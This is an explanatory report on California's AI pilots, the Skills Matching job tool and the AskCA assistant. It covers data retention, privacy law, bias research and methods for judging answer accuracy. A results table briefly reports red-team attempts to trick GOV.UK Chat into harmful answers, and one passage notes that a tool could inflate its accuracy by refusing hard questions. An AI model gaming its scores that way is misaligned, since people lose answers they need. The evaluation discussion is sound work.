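Skills Matching doesn't require an account. The state's announcements don't include its location on CalCareers, but the most likely place seems to be the "Find my Classification" link beside the job search on the home page.

The user uploads a résumé or enters information about their experience, and the tool suggests classifications. CalHR has not published a sample result, so it is unclear whether the tool explains its suggestions or ranks them. Each visit starts over, so users may want to copy the list.

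Next, the user should look up each classification's specification, the official document that sets out its duties and minimum qualifications. The tool can misjudge whether someone qualifies, and the hiring department will go by the specification.

Official advice differs on when to take the exam. CalCareers' *3 Steps To A State Job* puts the exam before the application, and the California Department of Technology's *How to Apply for a State Job Quick Guide* (2023) says people must pass it before they apply. But ODI lets its own applicants take it even after the interview, as long as they do so before it makes an offer. Taking the exam before applying is safer because it satisfies all three.

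State exams mostly ask about experience and training. According to ODI, the pass mark is 70%, there is no time limit, and anything candidates mention in the exam should also be on their résumé. Candidates need a CalCareers account at this stage. They may have to wait, because CalHR does not keep every exam open all the time. In November 2026, for example, CalCareers took the information technology exams offline for almost two weeks to replace them.

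After that, the applicant searches for vacancies in the classification and applies to each department. CalHR sets the policies, but each department's own human resources office screens and hires. Erickson said most recruitments should take about 90 days. Katie Howard-Davis, a childcare worker whom Abridged interviewed, applied to the state tax board at a job fair in May 2026 and had an interview in early June, but was still waiting for a decision when the article appeared in August. Skills Matching could have helped her find the job title, but it would not have shortened the wait.

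Skills Matching does not screen applicants or offer jobs, and its suggestions don't count as proof that a person qualifies. Nothing the state has announced indicates that hiring managers see the tool's results.

A separate hiring reform could make bad job suggestions waste more of applicants' time. CalHR's new hiring guide lets departments wait to check minimum qualifications until they have chosen candidates to interview, MyNewsLA reported. This saves managers a lot of time, but an applicant who trusted a bad suggestion could write a full application and be picked for an interview before anyone noticed that they didn't qualify.

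### An example: a shoe store manager

The applicant and the tool's replies in this example are invented, but the requirements are real. A woman in Fresno spent three years as a sales assistant in a shoe store and has managed it for the past five. She orders stock, sets prices, writes the staff schedule and deals with complaints. She has no college degree and has never worked for the government.

Analyst I, the entry level of the state's main series of office jobs, would be a good suggestion. It requires four years of "analytical, technical, clerical, and/or customer service duties", according to the California State Personnel Board's *Analyst Series* (2025). Her eight years in the store should be more than enough. College can replace the experience year for year. The board also lets people take the exam when they are within six months of meeting the requirement, but they need the full four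 years before starting the job.

A helpful reply might read, "Your customer service experience appears to meet the four-year requirement for Analyst I. The work is mostly research, data and reports, and you will need to pass an exam." She could quickly check the first sentence against the specification. She would learn from the second that she might be leaving the shop floor for a desk job. An Analyst I may compile data, answer complaints from the public or help draft regulations.

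Analyst II would be a worse suggestion because it requires the same four years plus another year of professional analytical or technical work at the level of an experienced Analyst I. She could argue that tracking sales and planning orders counts, but a reply that only called her "a strong match" would hide the fact that she might not qualify.

Manager II would be an even worse match, though the word "manager" appears throughout her résumé. It is a management job in state administration, unrelated to running a store. Manager II is the new name for Staff Services Manager III, according to CalHR's *Generalist Class Consolidation* (2025), a presentation on the merger. Because of the renaming, a tool that uses old documents might also send her to look for titles that no longer exist.

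Skills Matching may be most useful when it finds a job she would never have thought to search for. Prisons run shops for the people they hold, and a Prison Canteen Manager 1 needs two years of experience in purchasing, pricing, warehousing and marketing supplies, according to the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Prison Canteen Manager 1, Prison Canteen Manager 2* (2023). She has done most of that for five years. But the job also involves supervising prisoners, searching them for contraband and preventing escapes. A tool that compared only her skills with the requirements would rate the job an excellent match and might not mention these duties, which are the most likely to put her off.

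The tool's matches depend on how she describes her work. If her résumé lists only "store manager" and her sales figures, the tool may miss the customer service experience that qualifies her for Analyst I. She should describe her duties and include dates.

### How many people have used it

According to *Newsom Launches AI Tool to Match Californians' Skills With State Jobs*, the state first released Skills Matching in a soft launch, with little publicity. The state has not given the date. The earlier figures of about 21,500 clicks and nearly 8,000 people submitting a résumé or other information cover the period from the soft launch to Newsom's announcement on 19 October 2026.

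Dividing 8,000 people by 21,500 clicks gives about 37%, but this is neither a success rate nor the share of visitors who tried the tool, because one person can click several times. If the average visitor clicked twice, there were about 10,750 visitors and 74% of them submitted something. The count of 8,000 people may not be exact either. The tool has no accounts and keeps no data between sessions, so the state may have counted submissions, in which case someone who tried two versions of a résumé would count twice.

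The figures show real interest. If the soft launch took place on 30 September, as CalHR had planned, about 420 people a day used the tool in its first 19 days, or roughly 150,000 a year. Erickson expects the tool to help "hundreds of thousands of applicants", which would take more than a year at that rate.

Neither figure measures the quality of the suggestions. The state has not reported how many users went on to apply, how many got a job, or how often they met the requirements of the suggested classifications. In September, Governor Newsom's office wrote that early testers had found the approach especially helpful for people new to public service, but the only job seekers it listed among those testers were a dozen people at a job fair.

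### The promise not to keep résumés

The governor's office says the website does not store information from résumés or conversations, and that each use starts a new session with no retained data. This is a stronger promise than the one AskCA makes about its chats, described in "What happens to what users type."

The promise may not cover the company that supplies the language model. The tool presumably has to send a résumé's text to the model to analyze it, and the October wording covers only what is stored "on the website". The September announcement was broader, stating that the tool "does not store personal information", but neither statement addresses whether the company keeps a copy, even briefly. Users can largely avoid the issue by deleting their name, address and phone number before uploading, since the tool needs none of these to match skills.

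Keeping nothing also prevents CalHR from reviewing old sessions to find bad suggestions, and makes it hard to learn whether a user was later hired. CalHR would have to test the tool with invented résumés or ask users to volunteer for a follow-up. These limits are probably worth accepting for a tool that handles people's work histories.

### Whether the suggestions could be biased

Language models can treat equally qualified people differently. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including an older version of Claude, by having them score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. The researchers randomly assigned names that signaled gender and race, so differences in qualifications could not explain the gaps in scores between groups. The models scored women higher than similar men, and Black men lower than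 other similar candidates. The researchers estimated that these gaps could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

An earlier experiment came closer to what Skills Matching does because it measured how well résumés matched job descriptions. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) compared more than 500 résumés with more than 500 job descriptions using three models. The models favored names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in 11%.

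Both studies found a disadvantage for Black men, but their results for women conflict. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model and the task, so neither result applies directly to Skills Matching. Both studies also used models that are now at least two years old.

Unlike the tools in these studies, Skills Matching also doesn't rank people against each other. A biased version might therefore steer some people toward lower-paid jobs rather than push them down a list. Two people could upload the same résumé under different names, and one might be shown Analyst I while the other was shown a lower-paid clerical job. Neither would notice, because each would see only their own results. Deleting the name removes the most obvious clue to a person's background, but a college or volunteer group can still hint at it.

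CalHR could check for this fairly cheaply by submitting a few hundred invented résumés, changing only the names, and comparing the suggested classifications and their salaries. This would not require keeping any real person's data. CalHR does not appear to have published such a test.

### Whether the civil rights rules cover it

California's rules against employment discrimination by automated systems took effect on 1 October 2025. The state's Civil Rights Council adopted them under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, which also applies to the state as an employer. They cover any computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit, such as hiring, or "facilitates human decision making" about one.

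Whether that includes Skills Matching is debatable. CalHR could argue that, unlike screening software, the tool facilitates only the job seeker's own decision about where to apply. No official relies on the result, and a user who dislikes the suggestions can apply for any other job.

But besides screening tools, the rules' examples of automated systems include software that directs job advertisements to particular groups, which also affects people before they apply. The council's definition of "applicant" also includes someone who can prove that an employer's discriminatory practice deterred them from applying. Someone the tool steered away from better jobs because of race or sex could plausibly qualify. The rules therefore probably apply to Skills Matching if it discriminates, although this seems to be untested.

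Proving bias would be difficult. The rules require employers to keep data from automated systems for four years, but the wider definition of "applicant" does not apply to record-keeping, so CalHR may be free to discard the sessions of people who never file an application. A user who suspected bias would have only the suggestions they had saved and no one else's to compare them with.

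## What happens to what users type

The California Office of Data and Innovation saves every message users send to AskCA and every reply AskCA gives. The office uses these records to measure how well AskCA performs and to correct its answers.

### One conversation, from typing to deletion

The site starts collecting data before a user types anything. It records the user's browser and operating system, the time of the visit, the pages opened and the link that led to the site. The California Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) states in its privacy policy that this information does not identify users personally, but its notice on collection also lists the IP address, the number that identifies a user's internet connection. California law counts anything that reveals a user's "network location or identity" as personal information, so the policy is too reassuring if ODI keeps full IP addresses.

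Automated tools then remove names, addresses, email addresses and similar details from the chat. ODI says it does this "before we save any information for long-term review". That could mean the software cleans the chat before ODI saves it at all, or that ODI keeps the original for 60 days and cleans only what it saves for longer. ODI has not specified whether the staff who review conversations see the original or the cleaned version, so a reviewer may read exactly what the father typed.

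Removing names does not always make a person anonymous. A user who writes "I run the only bakery in town and my twins are both deaf" gives no name, address or email address, but their neighbors would recognize them. ODI's description of how it removes details from chats does not mention recordings or images. It has not disclosed whether it keeps the audio of a spoken question or only the text, or whether its tools can find a name in a photographed letter.

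ODI keeps a record of the chat for 60 days, in this case until 31 December 2026, and then deletes or anonymizes it. The father cannot choose which. ODI gives no time limit for anonymized chats, so a version of his question could stay in its files indefinitely.

### Research data can last two years

The 60-day limit applies to chats. The California Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) keeps opinions, session recordings and other material from pilot research only as long as its analysis requires, up to two years, according to its statement of participants' rights. If the father also takes part in a recorded research session on 1 November 2026, ODI may keep the recording until 1 November 2028.

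If the recording shows his screen, it probably includes his conversation with AskCA, and the text could remain in the research files for 22 months after ODI has deleted the chat. ODI has not explained which of the two retention periods would apply. He can ask before the session what the researchers will record.

ODI promises participants that it removes personal details before analysis and never connects them to specific comments. Anonymous data stays in the analysis even if a participant leaves the study. This is normal in research, because recalculating every finding after each withdrawal would be impractical, and ODI could not identify one person's answers in truly anonymous data.

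Emails to ODI may fall outside both limits. A tester who reports a wrong answer by email reveals their email address and often their name, and ODI has not published how long it keeps these emails.

### Four statements about sharing

ODI describes its sharing of data in four places on the AskCA site, and the descriptions differ.

| Page | Private companies | Other government agencies | Law enforcement |
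|---|---|---|---|
| Information page | No sharing | No sharing | No sharing |
| Conditions of use | Only if the law requires it | State staff who can help the user; others only if the law requires it | No separate rule |
| Privacy policy | Contractors and service providers | State and local agencies that support or oversee ODI's programs, or need the data for their duties | Government agencies, for "general law enforcement purposes" |
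| Notice on collection | Third-party service providers support AskCA | Mentions state agencies and the federal government | Mentions law enforcement |

ODI promises on AskCA's information page not to sell users' data, and nothing on the other pages allows it to.

The differences over contractors can mostly be reconciled. AskCA uses Claude, a private company's model, so it can answer the father only if his question reaches a computer that runs Claude. That computer may belong to Anthropic or to a cloud company. If "share" means giving data to others for their own purposes, ODI can use contractors to run AskCA and still say it doesn't share data. Many organizations use the word this way, but most residents probably don't. ODI would avoid the confusion by naming the companies that process chats.

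The conditions of use and the privacy policy contradict each other on local agencies and law enforcement. In the conditions of use, the California Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) rules out sharing with "non-state organizations unless required by law". County welfare offices, city police departments and the FBI are all non-state organizations, yet under the privacy policy ODI may give them data in some circumstances when no law requires it. The narrow meaning of "share" doesn't resolve the contradiction, because these agencies would use the data for their own work.

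The information page may be worded as it is because it is older. It was online by 10 September, about three weeks before the other three documents took effect. The conditions of use and the privacy policy also conflict, but age can't explain that because both took effect on 30 September. ODI doesn't specify which of them prevails. The privacy policy is safer to rely on because it is more detailed and ODI promises less in it. ODI also commits to posting changes to the privacy policy 30 days before applying them, but it can change the conditions of use without notice.

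State law requires the notice on collection to list known or foreseeable disclosures to other agencies. GovBuddy's *AB 1337*, a page that tracks a privacy bill, reproduces the requirement. ODI's notice contains almost the same words, "any known or foreseeable disclosures which may be made", in a sentence with no main verb. ODI seems to have copied the instruction into the notice without listing the disclosures.

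### What the Information Practices Act protects

The Information Practices Act of 1977 governs how California's state agencies collect, keep and disclose personal information. The better-known California Consumer Privacy Act covers businesses, not government, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis *AB 1337 (Ward)* (2025). The committee adds that the 1977 act typically binds state agencies' private contractors.

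The act bars an agency from disclosing personal information in a way that links it to the person, but it has a long list of exceptions, given in full in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.24*. ODI may disclose information to its own employees and agents who need it for their duties, and to another agency that needs it for a compatible purpose. It must try to notify the person before complying with a subpoena, unless the law forbids notification. The exception for search warrants doesn't require an attempt to notify.

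Under the act, law enforcement agencies may receive information when an investigation of unlawful activity requires it. This is narrower than the "general law enforcement purposes" in ODI's privacy policy. The act should prevail, because ODI states in the policy that the law controls if the two conflict.

A larger gap is that the act doesn't cover local agencies. If ODI passed the father's chat to a county, the act wouldn't limit what the county did with it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee was worried about this kind of transfer, citing the San Diego County sheriff, who had refused to follow a county policy limiting cooperation with federal immigration authorities. There is no sign that ODI has given AskCA chats to any sheriff, but a tester asking about help for an undocumented relative has good reason to leave out anything that could identify the relative.

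The act's protection of a chat depends on how ODI stores it. The act defines a "record" as information about a person that an agency keeps under a name, a voice print, an assigned number or another identifier, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.3*. A chat with the names removed and no account number attached might not qualify. But testers have to verify their identity to join the pilot, and ODI has not disclosed whether it stores their chats under their accounts. If it does, the father's chat is probably a record even if he never types his name. He would then have a stronger right to see it, but ODI could also trace it to him.

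AB 1337, by Assembly Member Christopher Ward, would bring local agencies under the act and drop the requirement that a record be filed under an identifier. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy sponsored it, and a coalition of local public bodies opposed it. A final committee hearing was set for June 2026, but Ward had it canceled, GovBuddy reported. The June version of the bill would not take effect until 1 January 2028, too late to help testers in the current pilot.

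People can sue an agency that violates the act. A court can order the agency to stop and, in some cases, award damages, including for mental suffering, plus legal fees. An employee who intentionally violates the act can lose their job.

### Whether a chat is a public record

ODI warns in its privacy policy that "all information we collect through this website is public record". California's Public Records Act gives everyone a right to inspect government records unless an exemption applies. ODI adds that electronically collected personal information and most sensitive personal information are exempt.

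This exemption is narrower than it sounds. It appears in Counsel Stack's *California § 7927.400* and covers "electronically collected personal information" as another statute defines it. That definition, which FindLaw reproduces from section 11015.5 of the Government Code, includes names, addresses and medical history but leaves out "any information manually submitted to a state agency by a user". The exemption clearly covers the father's IP address, but on a plain reading it doesn't cover his question, because he submitted it manually by typing it into the chat.

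The definition also leaves out information about people acting in a business capacity. A café owner who asks AskCA about permits for her business may get even less protection than the father, although starting a business is one of the situations AskCA is meant for.

State offices don't seem to apply the definition consistently. In its privacy policy, the California Department of Technology quotes the exclusion, then says personal information people send by email, form or survey is not subject to public records requests. But elsewhere in the policy, it warns that information people volunteer may become a public record.

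If a reporter requested every AskCA chat about child care from November, ODI would still have grounds to withhold personal details, because the Public Records Act has other exemptions for privacy and the state constitution protects privacy as a right. The reporter would most likely get chats with identifying details removed, or none at all, though the question seems to be untested for a government chatbot. Releasing redacted chats would be useful because it would let people outside government see how AskCA answers real questions.

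Because of the same definition, two of ODI's other promises don't clearly cover the words a person types. ODI promises not to share or sell "electronically collected personal information" without written consent, and it offers to delete such information on request. The Information Practices Act still limits disclosure of a person's typed words when they identify someone, and ODI offers pilot participants a broader right to delete their "personal data".

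### The promise not to train the model

ODI writes on AskCA's information page, "We do NOT train the model based on your conversations". Training changes a model's internal settings so that it responds differently, and a model can occasionally repeat passages from its training data. ODI's promise is meant to keep the father's account of his family from turning up in an answer to somebody else.

ODI also says that every question helps it improve AskCA. This is compatible with the promise because staff can improve AskCA's answers without changing the model. For example, if 50 parents ask about child care and AskCA keeps leaving out the income limit, staff can correct the source page or rewrite the assistant's instructions.

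However, the promise has a weak legal basis. It doesn't appear in the privacy policy, the notice on collection or the conditions of use. In the conditions, the California Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) claims an "unlimited right to use any information submitted via this site", apart from submissions under a separate contract. I see no reason to think ODI plans to train a model on chats, but it could strengthen the promise by repeating it in the privacy policy.

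ODI's "we" may not include Anthropic, so Anthropic's own terms are important. When the California Governor's Office announced the state's agreement with Anthropic, it gave no terms on data retention or training. Under its standard terms, Anthropic doesn't train by default on what customers send through its commercial products. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists Claude Gov, the government version of Claude, among those products.

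Anthropic may still train on data in two main cases: when someone reports a chat to it as feedback, for instance with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and when a customer chooses to allow it. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describes a program through which customers can give this permission. The customer here is the state, so the father could not make that choice himself. Emailing ODI about a bad answer would not send his chat to Anthropic unless ODI forwarded it.

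### How long Anthropic may keep a copy

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the standard terms require Anthropic to delete questions and answers within 30 days if ODI reaches Claude directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API). Anthropic would then delete its copy of the father's chat about a month before ODI's limit. If its safety software flags a chat as breaking its usage policy, Anthropic can keep the chat for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven.

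| Material from 1 November 2026 | Who keeps it | Latest date under the published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, standard API terms | Anthropic | 1 December 2026 |
| Chat record | ODI | 31 December 2026, then deleted or anonymized |
| Research session recording | ODI | 1 November 2028 |
| Chat flagged as a policy violation | Anthropic | 1 November 2028 |
| Chat sent to Anthropic as feedback | Anthropic | 1 November 2031 |
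| Safety scores for a flagged chat | Anthropic | 1 November 2033 |
| Anonymized chat | ODI | No published limit |

A question about child care is very unlikely to be flagged. Anthropic may also keep data longer when required by law or when needed to enforce its policy.

California may have negotiated stricter terms. Anthropic offers some customers zero data retention, which means it doesn't store their data after returning an answer, except to comply with the law or combat misuse, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Since 9 June 2026, this option has not applied to Anthropic's most capable models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) requires the company to keep data from Mythos-class models for 30 days for safety checks, whatever the customer has arranged. By default, no Anthropic employee can read these conversations, and the company logs every exception.

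The state could also be running Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, where Anthropic generally has no access to what users type, although its rules for the most capable models still apply. ODI says it stores AskCA's data in the United States, but it hasn't disclosed which version of Claude it uses or which company hosts the model, so people outside the project can't tell which of Anthropic's rules apply to the father's chat.

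### Protecting, seeing and deleting personal data

The father can avoid most of these problems by typing less about himself. He could ask, "Which programs help a working parent in Fresno County pay for care for two children under five?" That gives AskCA enough detail to help, and the question could come from thousands of people.

1. Leave out identifying details. Besides the addresses, Social Security numbers and health information that ODI warns against, it is sensible to leave out names, case numbers, driver's license numbers and immigration status, including those of relatives. If an attachment is really necessary, cover the personal details before photographing it.

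2. Save a copy of any useful answer. The father may want to look at it again after ODI has deleted the chat, and keeping his own copy is easier than requesting one.

3. Ask early to see the data. He can email ODI's privacy officer at privacy@innovation.ca.gov and ask whether the office has any records about him, a right confirmed in Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.32*. He should give the date and time of the chat and mention any research session. ODI may ask for proof of identity. It normally has 30 days to let him inspect active records, and if it misses the deadline, the law treats this as a refusal, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. If ODI receives his request on 1 December, its deadline is 31 December, the last day of the 60-day period. He would do better to write in November.

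4. Ask who has received the data. The Information Practices Act requires agencies to log certain disclosures, and people may inspect the log. An agency has to keep it for three years or until it destroys the record, whichever comes first. For a chat that ODI deletes after 60 days, the log may therefore disappear at the same time.

5. Correct mistakes in writing. This is most useful for survey answers and account details, such as a wrong zip code. ODI has 30 days to make the correction or explain its refusal, under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.35*. If it refuses, he can ask for a review by the head of the office or a designated official. If that fails too, he can file a statement of disagreement, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.36*.

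6. Request deletion of both the chat and any research data. He should cite the participants' rights, because the general deletion right may not cover what he typed. The California Office of Data and Innovation promises participants a response within 15 days, though not that it will finish deleting the data by then, and it may keep whatever the law requires. It may also be unable to find a chat from which it has already removed everything that pointed to him.

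## Judging whether the pilot works

AskCA works if its users get correct answers and then reach the services they need. By early December 2026, the state had published no figures on either. It had published only a count of the people who helped before the launch: more than 140 fire recovery leaders and Altadena survivors, a dozen job seekers and more than 100 general testers.

### What the early testing can show

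The California Governor's Office wrote that the prototype was "researched and tested" with these groups, so some of the roughly 250 people may have talked about their experience of the fires without trying the software. The office did not say what the others did or what ODI learned.

Sessions like these are good for finding out whether people understand a tool and want it. If a survivor looks at the empty text box and can't think what to type, ODI has found a real problem. A dozen people are enough for this. If a button confuses one user in four, there is a 97% chance that it will confuse at least one of 12 testers.

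They are a poor way to find out how often the answers are wrong, partly because most people who need to ask a question can't tell whether the reply is correct. The fire recovery leaders may be an exception, since they know the programs. The other difficulty is the number of answers. The calculations below are illustrations, not AskCA's actual results.

Suppose each of the 12 job seekers asked one unrelated question, and an expert found no serious error in any of the replies. The true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 22%. At that rate, the chance of getting 12 answers without a serious error is 0.78 to the 12th power, or about 5%, and statisticians working at 95% confidence rule out only rates that would make the result less likely than that. The limit falls to about 3% after 100 answers with no serious errors, and to 1% after about 300.

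Measuring accuracy takes even more answers. If AskCA is right about 90% of the time, graders need roughly 860 answers to estimate that figure to within 2 percentage points. The formula is 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.02², where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. If each of the 250 early participants had supplied one graded answer, the margin would have been almost 4 points.

These sums assume that the answers are independent and that the questions resemble those the public will ask. If 12 people all ask about the same FEMA deadline, their answers are closer to one trial than to 12. Staff who write test questions also tend to use the words on their own website. Before Cal Fire released its chatbot, a team of about four tested it with questions they expected from the public, according to The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025). Reporters then found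 that the chatbot listed supplies when asked what to put in an "evacuation kit" but not when asked about a "go bag". ODI could catch such failures by asking AskCA each test question in several wordings, including some taken from pilot conversations.

### Who is measuring AskCA

Stanford RegLab announced on launch day that it would be AskCA's "independent evaluator" and would develop and carry out a framework to assess the tool's effectiveness and reliability. According to the governor's office, RegLab and U.S. Digital Response also help improve AskCA, which gives them some stake in the result. RegLab could limit the problem by publishing its method before it has any findings. As of 4 December, its news page listed neither a method nor a result for AskCA. (RegLab works by arrangement with ODI, separately from the state-designated auditors covered in "The auditor laws and the rules that apply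 to AskCA".)

RegLab's director, Daniel Ho, told The Markup in 2025 that an agency should preferably decide how a chatbot must perform before it picks a vendor, and that an independent third party should ideally write the benchmarks. ODI did not follow the first recommendation for AskCA, because it had already built the prototype on Claude when RegLab announced that it would develop a framework. Ho also wants an evaluation of benefits and risks before release, and there is still time for that before AskCA opens to the general public.

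RegLab's earlier work is the best reason to expect a serious evaluation. It helped Colorado's labor department develop an AI tool that suggests questions to the officials who decide unemployment claims. The team then ran a randomized controlled trial with real officials and historical cases and published the findings, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool*. RegLab has also published unwelcome results about other people's products. Its 2024 study of two popular AI legal tools found that they still made things up at "alarming rates".

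Ho and two colleagues published a general guide, *A Blueprint for Evaluating AI in Public Administration*, on 11 November. The guide is probably the best available clue to how his team will test AskCA, although the summary on Stanford HAI's *Regulation, Policy, Governance* page doesn't mention the assistant.

Less is known about U.S. Digital Response's role. It co-published the Center for Public Sector AI's *AI-Ready* (2024), a guide for health and human services agencies considering AI. The guide includes sections on defining success and failure and on public reporting. ODI has not published a definition of success for AskCA. On AskCA's information page, ODI says that it tests for bias and accessibility and that independent partners evaluate quality, fairness and safety, but it gives no results there.

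The evaluators can probably see some pilot data, because the California Office of Data and Innovation's statement of participants' rights allows the office to share the minimum necessary with approved partners that follow strict privacy rules. The evaluators will have to grade chats within 60 days or work from anonymized copies. If the town has been removed from a copy, they may be unable to tell whether AskCA picked the right county.

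### Correct and complete answers

The closest published comparison is GOV.UK Chat, which the British government officially launched in its GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026 (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). Like AskCA, it uses Claude and answers from official material. Its early testing was also small, with a dozen users trying it before the team invited 1,000 more (Government Digital Service, *The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024). By then, experts had been grading its answers at each stage.

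The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives results from two later public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks.

| Measure | Latest result | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 90%, up from 76% at the earliest benchmark | Experts and automated tools; 1,338 questions reviewed in the app pilot |
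| Questions answered | 88% of those within its scope | Sample not stated |
| Users who found it useful | 73% | App survey, apparently 45 responses |
| Users who were satisfied | 64% | The same survey |
| Average wait for an answer | 10.7 seconds | Sample not stated |
| Attempts to trick it into a harmful answer | None of 508 succeeded | Both pilots |

Assessors count an answer toward the British tool's 90% accuracy figure only if it meets all the standards for published government content. Many of the answers that failed dealt with only part of the question, so the tool was not necessarily giving false information one time in ten. But leaving something out can be just as harmful. If AskCA tells the Altadena renter about a rent program but omits the deadline, she may miss the deadline even if every sentence in the answer is true.

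The 90% figure may also overstate how often people got an accurate answer. If it covers only questions that GOV.UK Chat answered, and the tool answered 88% of those within its scope, then people got an accurate answer to about 79% of the questions it should have been able to handle. It's unclear from the published account which questions the accuracy figure includes. When ODI publishes its own accuracy figure, it should specify which questions are included.

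The British team also grades whether an answer sticks to the retrieved pages separately from whether it is accurate and complete. An answer can follow an outdated page and still be wrong. Language models do some of the grading, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). This makes it practical to grade thousands of answers, but the grading model may overlook the same condition that the answering model left out. Experts need to regrade a sample to find out how far to trust the automated scores.

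Outside testers were less impressed. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British tax organization, put common tax questions to the app in May 2026. Its *New GOV.UK chatbot* describes some results as encouraging and others as limited. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), summarizing the same test, calls the tool helpful for pointing people to information but possibly still limited in accuracy. These findings are consistent with an average of 90% across all topics, because the app could do worse on tax than on other subjects. AskCA could likewise do well on driver's licenses and badly on disaster aid, where mistakes do more harm.

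User ratings are a poor substitute for grading the answers. In 2023, nearly 70% of users found GOV.UK Chat useful, even though the Government Digital Service said its accuracy needed work. The later figure of 73% is hardly different, and with only 45 responses, its margin of error is about 13 points either way. Accuracy, meanwhile, rose by 14 points from the first benchmark. The two surveys covered different people, so the comparison is rough. Still, it fits the expectation that users can judge whether an answer is clear and quick, but seldom whether it is right.

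GOV.UK Chat's task is easier than AskCA's because it draws only on the guidance on one national website. AskCA also has to cover California's counties, and there is good evidence that local questions are harder. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with web search on 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in the United States, Canada and Australia. On average, the models answered 65.6% of national questions correctly, 62.6% of state or provincial ones and 56.7% of local ones.

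The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78%, and the better of the two Claude models scored 63%. Five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93% on a sample of 150 questions. These scores aren't a forecast for AskCA, because each question had eight options, often without the real-life context that would show which ones mattered, and a model got credit only for choosing exactly the right set. The models also date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would very probably do better. The drop from national to local questions is the more useful finding, because it means a single statewide average for AskCA could hide much worse answers about counties.

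To find the source of the errors, Liu and colleagues also gave each model the correct official page for every question it had missed and asked again. In 72% of failures, the model answered correctly once it had the page, but had originally not searched or had searched without finding it. In most of the others, the model had found the page but still answered wrongly. If AskCA fails in the same way, ODI will gain more from improving its search than from switching to a stronger model. Graders should therefore record whether AskCA retrieved the right page as well as whether the answer was correct.

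How AskCA searches could also matter a lot. In the same study, a single search raised models' average score by less than 1 point compared with working from memory, while letting models decide when and what to search over several rounds raised it by 10 points. ODI's phrase "in real time" could describe either method.

### Knowing when not to answer

A good assistant tells users when official sources don't contain an answer, but language models tend not to. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 22,066 question-and-answer pairs built from GOV.UK pages. The models seldom declined to answer and wrote at length, and the quality of their answers varied so much that the researchers thought it undermined their usefulness. This variation matters even if the average answer is good, because a resident sees only one answer and can't tell whether it is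 a bad one.

A tool can raise its accuracy by refusing difficult questions, and counting refusals doesn't solve this problem. AskCA could score 100% by answering only the 100 easiest of 1,000 questions, but it would be nearly useless. If it answered all 1,000, it would probably make up some answers. ODI needs to report how often AskCA refuses when an official page has the answer, and how often it answers when no official page does. Measuring the second requires trick questions, such as one about a grant that doesn't exist.

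The choice of sources affects both figures. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues tested an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union (*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, 2026). The system answered each of 287 questions twice, once from a collection of expert-written articles and once from the open web, and five experts reviewed a large share of the answers. Web search covered more questions, but the experts objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers they reviewed. With the collection, the model more often replied that it lacked the information. That was the right response, but it was necessary more often because nobody had updated the articles since 2013.

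Einarsson and colleagues also tried telling the model which websites to trust, but the share of citations that went to those sites rose only from 12% to 21%. ODI says that AskCA searches official sources, but it hasn't disclosed whether the software blocks all other sites or Claude is only told to avoid them. On this evidence, instructions alone would be a weak safeguard. Evaluators could check whether AskCA keeps to official sources by counting how many of its links lead to government pages.

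An assistant has other options besides answering and refusing. GOV.UK Chat gives a partial answer when official guidance covers only part of a question, and it now asks for more detail when a question is ambiguous. The Government Digital Service added these requests for detail after finding that some users got no answer because of how they had phrased a question. An evaluator who counted every such reply as a failure to answer would penalize AskCA for correctly asking the renter which county she lived in.

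### Equal quality in Spanish

The state has published no comparison of AskCA's answers in English and Spanish, and the studies of public-service questions described above offer little help. The studies by Liu et al. and Majithia et al. used only English, though the Open Data Institute, the British research body behind the second (unrelated to California's ODI), plans to add Welsh. Einarsson et al. note that models still do better in English than in Icelandic, but Icelandic has only about 370,000 speakers. Models are trained on far more Spanish, so the gap between English and Spanish should be smaller.

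English-only source pages may be a bigger problem than the quality of the model's Spanish. If a county publishes its rent relief page only in English, AskCA has to translate the conditions, and the user can't easily check the answer against the page. A test of grammar and vocabulary alone would miss this. Test questions translated from polished English into polished Spanish would also be unrealistic, because many people will type quickly, mix the two languages or use the English name of a program.

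Detecting a difference in accuracy between languages also requires grading many answers. If AskCA were right 90% of the time in English and 85% in Spanish, evaluators would need to grade about 680 answers in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If few Spanish speakers volunteer for the pilot, ODI will have to recruit them or pay people to write test questions. The number of languages a tool offers doesn't indicate its quality. Nebraska's motor vehicle assistant handled 50 languages, but the state published no accuracy figure for any of them.

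### Reaching the service, saving time and avoiding calls

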